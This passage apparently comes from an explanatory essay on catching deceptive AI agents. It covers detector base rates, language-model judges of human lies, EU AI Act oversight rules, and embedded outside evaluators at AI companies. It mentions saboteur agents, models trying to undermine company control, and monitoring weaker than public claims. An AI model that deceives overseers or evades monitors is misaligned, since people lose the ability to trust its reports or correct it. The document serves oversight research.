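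Overruling an accusation was usually a mistake in this experiment because half of the statements were lies, but it would usually be correct where deception is rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 89% of honest reports and 89% of deceptive ones, and that 100 of 10,000 reports are deceptive. It would make 89 correct accusations and 1,089 false ones. A reviewer who dismissed every accusation would be right 92% of the time but would catch none of the deceptive reports.

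Such a detector is better used to choose which reports people should investigate. Reviewers would examine 1,178 reports instead of 10,000, and 89 of the 100 deceptive ones would be among them. This works only if reviewers check the logs for each flagged report rather than weighing the flag against their own impression.

Other research suggests that human judgement adds little when people see no more evidence than the machine does. In a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, described by Loconte and colleagues, an algorithm was 69% accurate at detecting lies, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which people and AI together tended to do better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, and worse where the AI was better. The Anthropic auditor who found two saboteurs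 that an automated summary had missed had more evidence than the summary contained, because he went back to the original conversations.

### Language models as judges

The researchers in that experiment made the detector accurate, but real language models are much worse at judging short human statements. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, which Levine co-wrote, covers 39,200 verdicts by four models on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of statements true.

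If lies and truths were equally common, those two figures imply that the models caught about 46% of lies and wrongly flagged 37% of honest speakers. These rates give a d' of about 0.24, the same as the human average, so replacing a human judge with one of these models would change very little on this task.

The instructions changed how often the models called statements true far more than they changed accuracy. Each model judged the statements under seven theories of deception. The models called 32.2% of statements true under the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, and 88.1% under truth-default theory. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. A suspicious prompt may therefore make a company's AI monitor accuse more often without making it more accurate, much as warnings do with people.

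Some earlier models were even more inclined to judge statements true. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* describes a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost everything true, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. The models still had a substantial truth bias when they were told the real proportion of lies. But in 2025, Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini 1.5 Flash judged most people's accounts of their friends to be true and most people accused of cheating to be lying. The bias depends on the model and the material, so a company would have to measure it on its own work.

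These results probably understate what an AI monitor can do. The models judged only what a person had said, whereas a monitor can compare an agent's report with its actions and sometimes its reasoning. Two of the four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, also date from 2024. The unannounced test cases used to measure human reviewers' catch rate can also measure a monitor's, and in much larger numbers because a monitor doesn't tire.

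### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, discussed in the first section, does not apply yet. It will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028.

The article relies on overseers' awareness to guard against automation bias, but evidence from warnings and training suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. It doesn't require anyone to measure how many problems overseers catch. It also covers only the error of relying too much on a machine, although people can also rely on one too little, as Loconte and colleagues' participants did with an accurate machine.

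The article sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second reviewer could also help catch deception. If each of two reviewers had an independent 8.4% chance of catching a deceptive report, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.916², or about 16%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a report that fools one reviewer is likely to fool another, and each may rely on the other to be careful.

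### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to their internal work. These evaluators have a reason to look for problems, so they bring a suspicion that routine reviewers often lack.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

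METR had already examined Anthropic's safeguards under older terms that included a veto. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the resulting review, published on 20 October. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but said this was mainly because the models couldn't cause one, rather than because of the safeguards. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitors responded, METR also concluded that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. It recommended testing the whole monitoring system by attacking it, much like the undercover airport tests.

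Redactions can leave readers unable to check such conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

OpenAI announced four narrower pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Two of the projects deal directly with deception.

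Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development.

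Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to assess how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can read models' raw reasoning and many records of past training and tests, and they take no payment from OpenAI. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused.

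OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its access doesn't meet that description. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

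Contact with employees matters because people usually discover lies through third parties and outside evidence. An engineer may mention an odd result that no evaluator would have thought to look for. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

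None of these arrangements alone will produce a catch rate for routine review, because a few specialists examining a company's models are not doing its reviewers' daily work. But evaluators with this access could run unannounced tests and publish the results. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitors and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment. Extending such a test to the people who receive the monitors' alerts would show whether they act on those alerts.

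The companies still set most of the terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.
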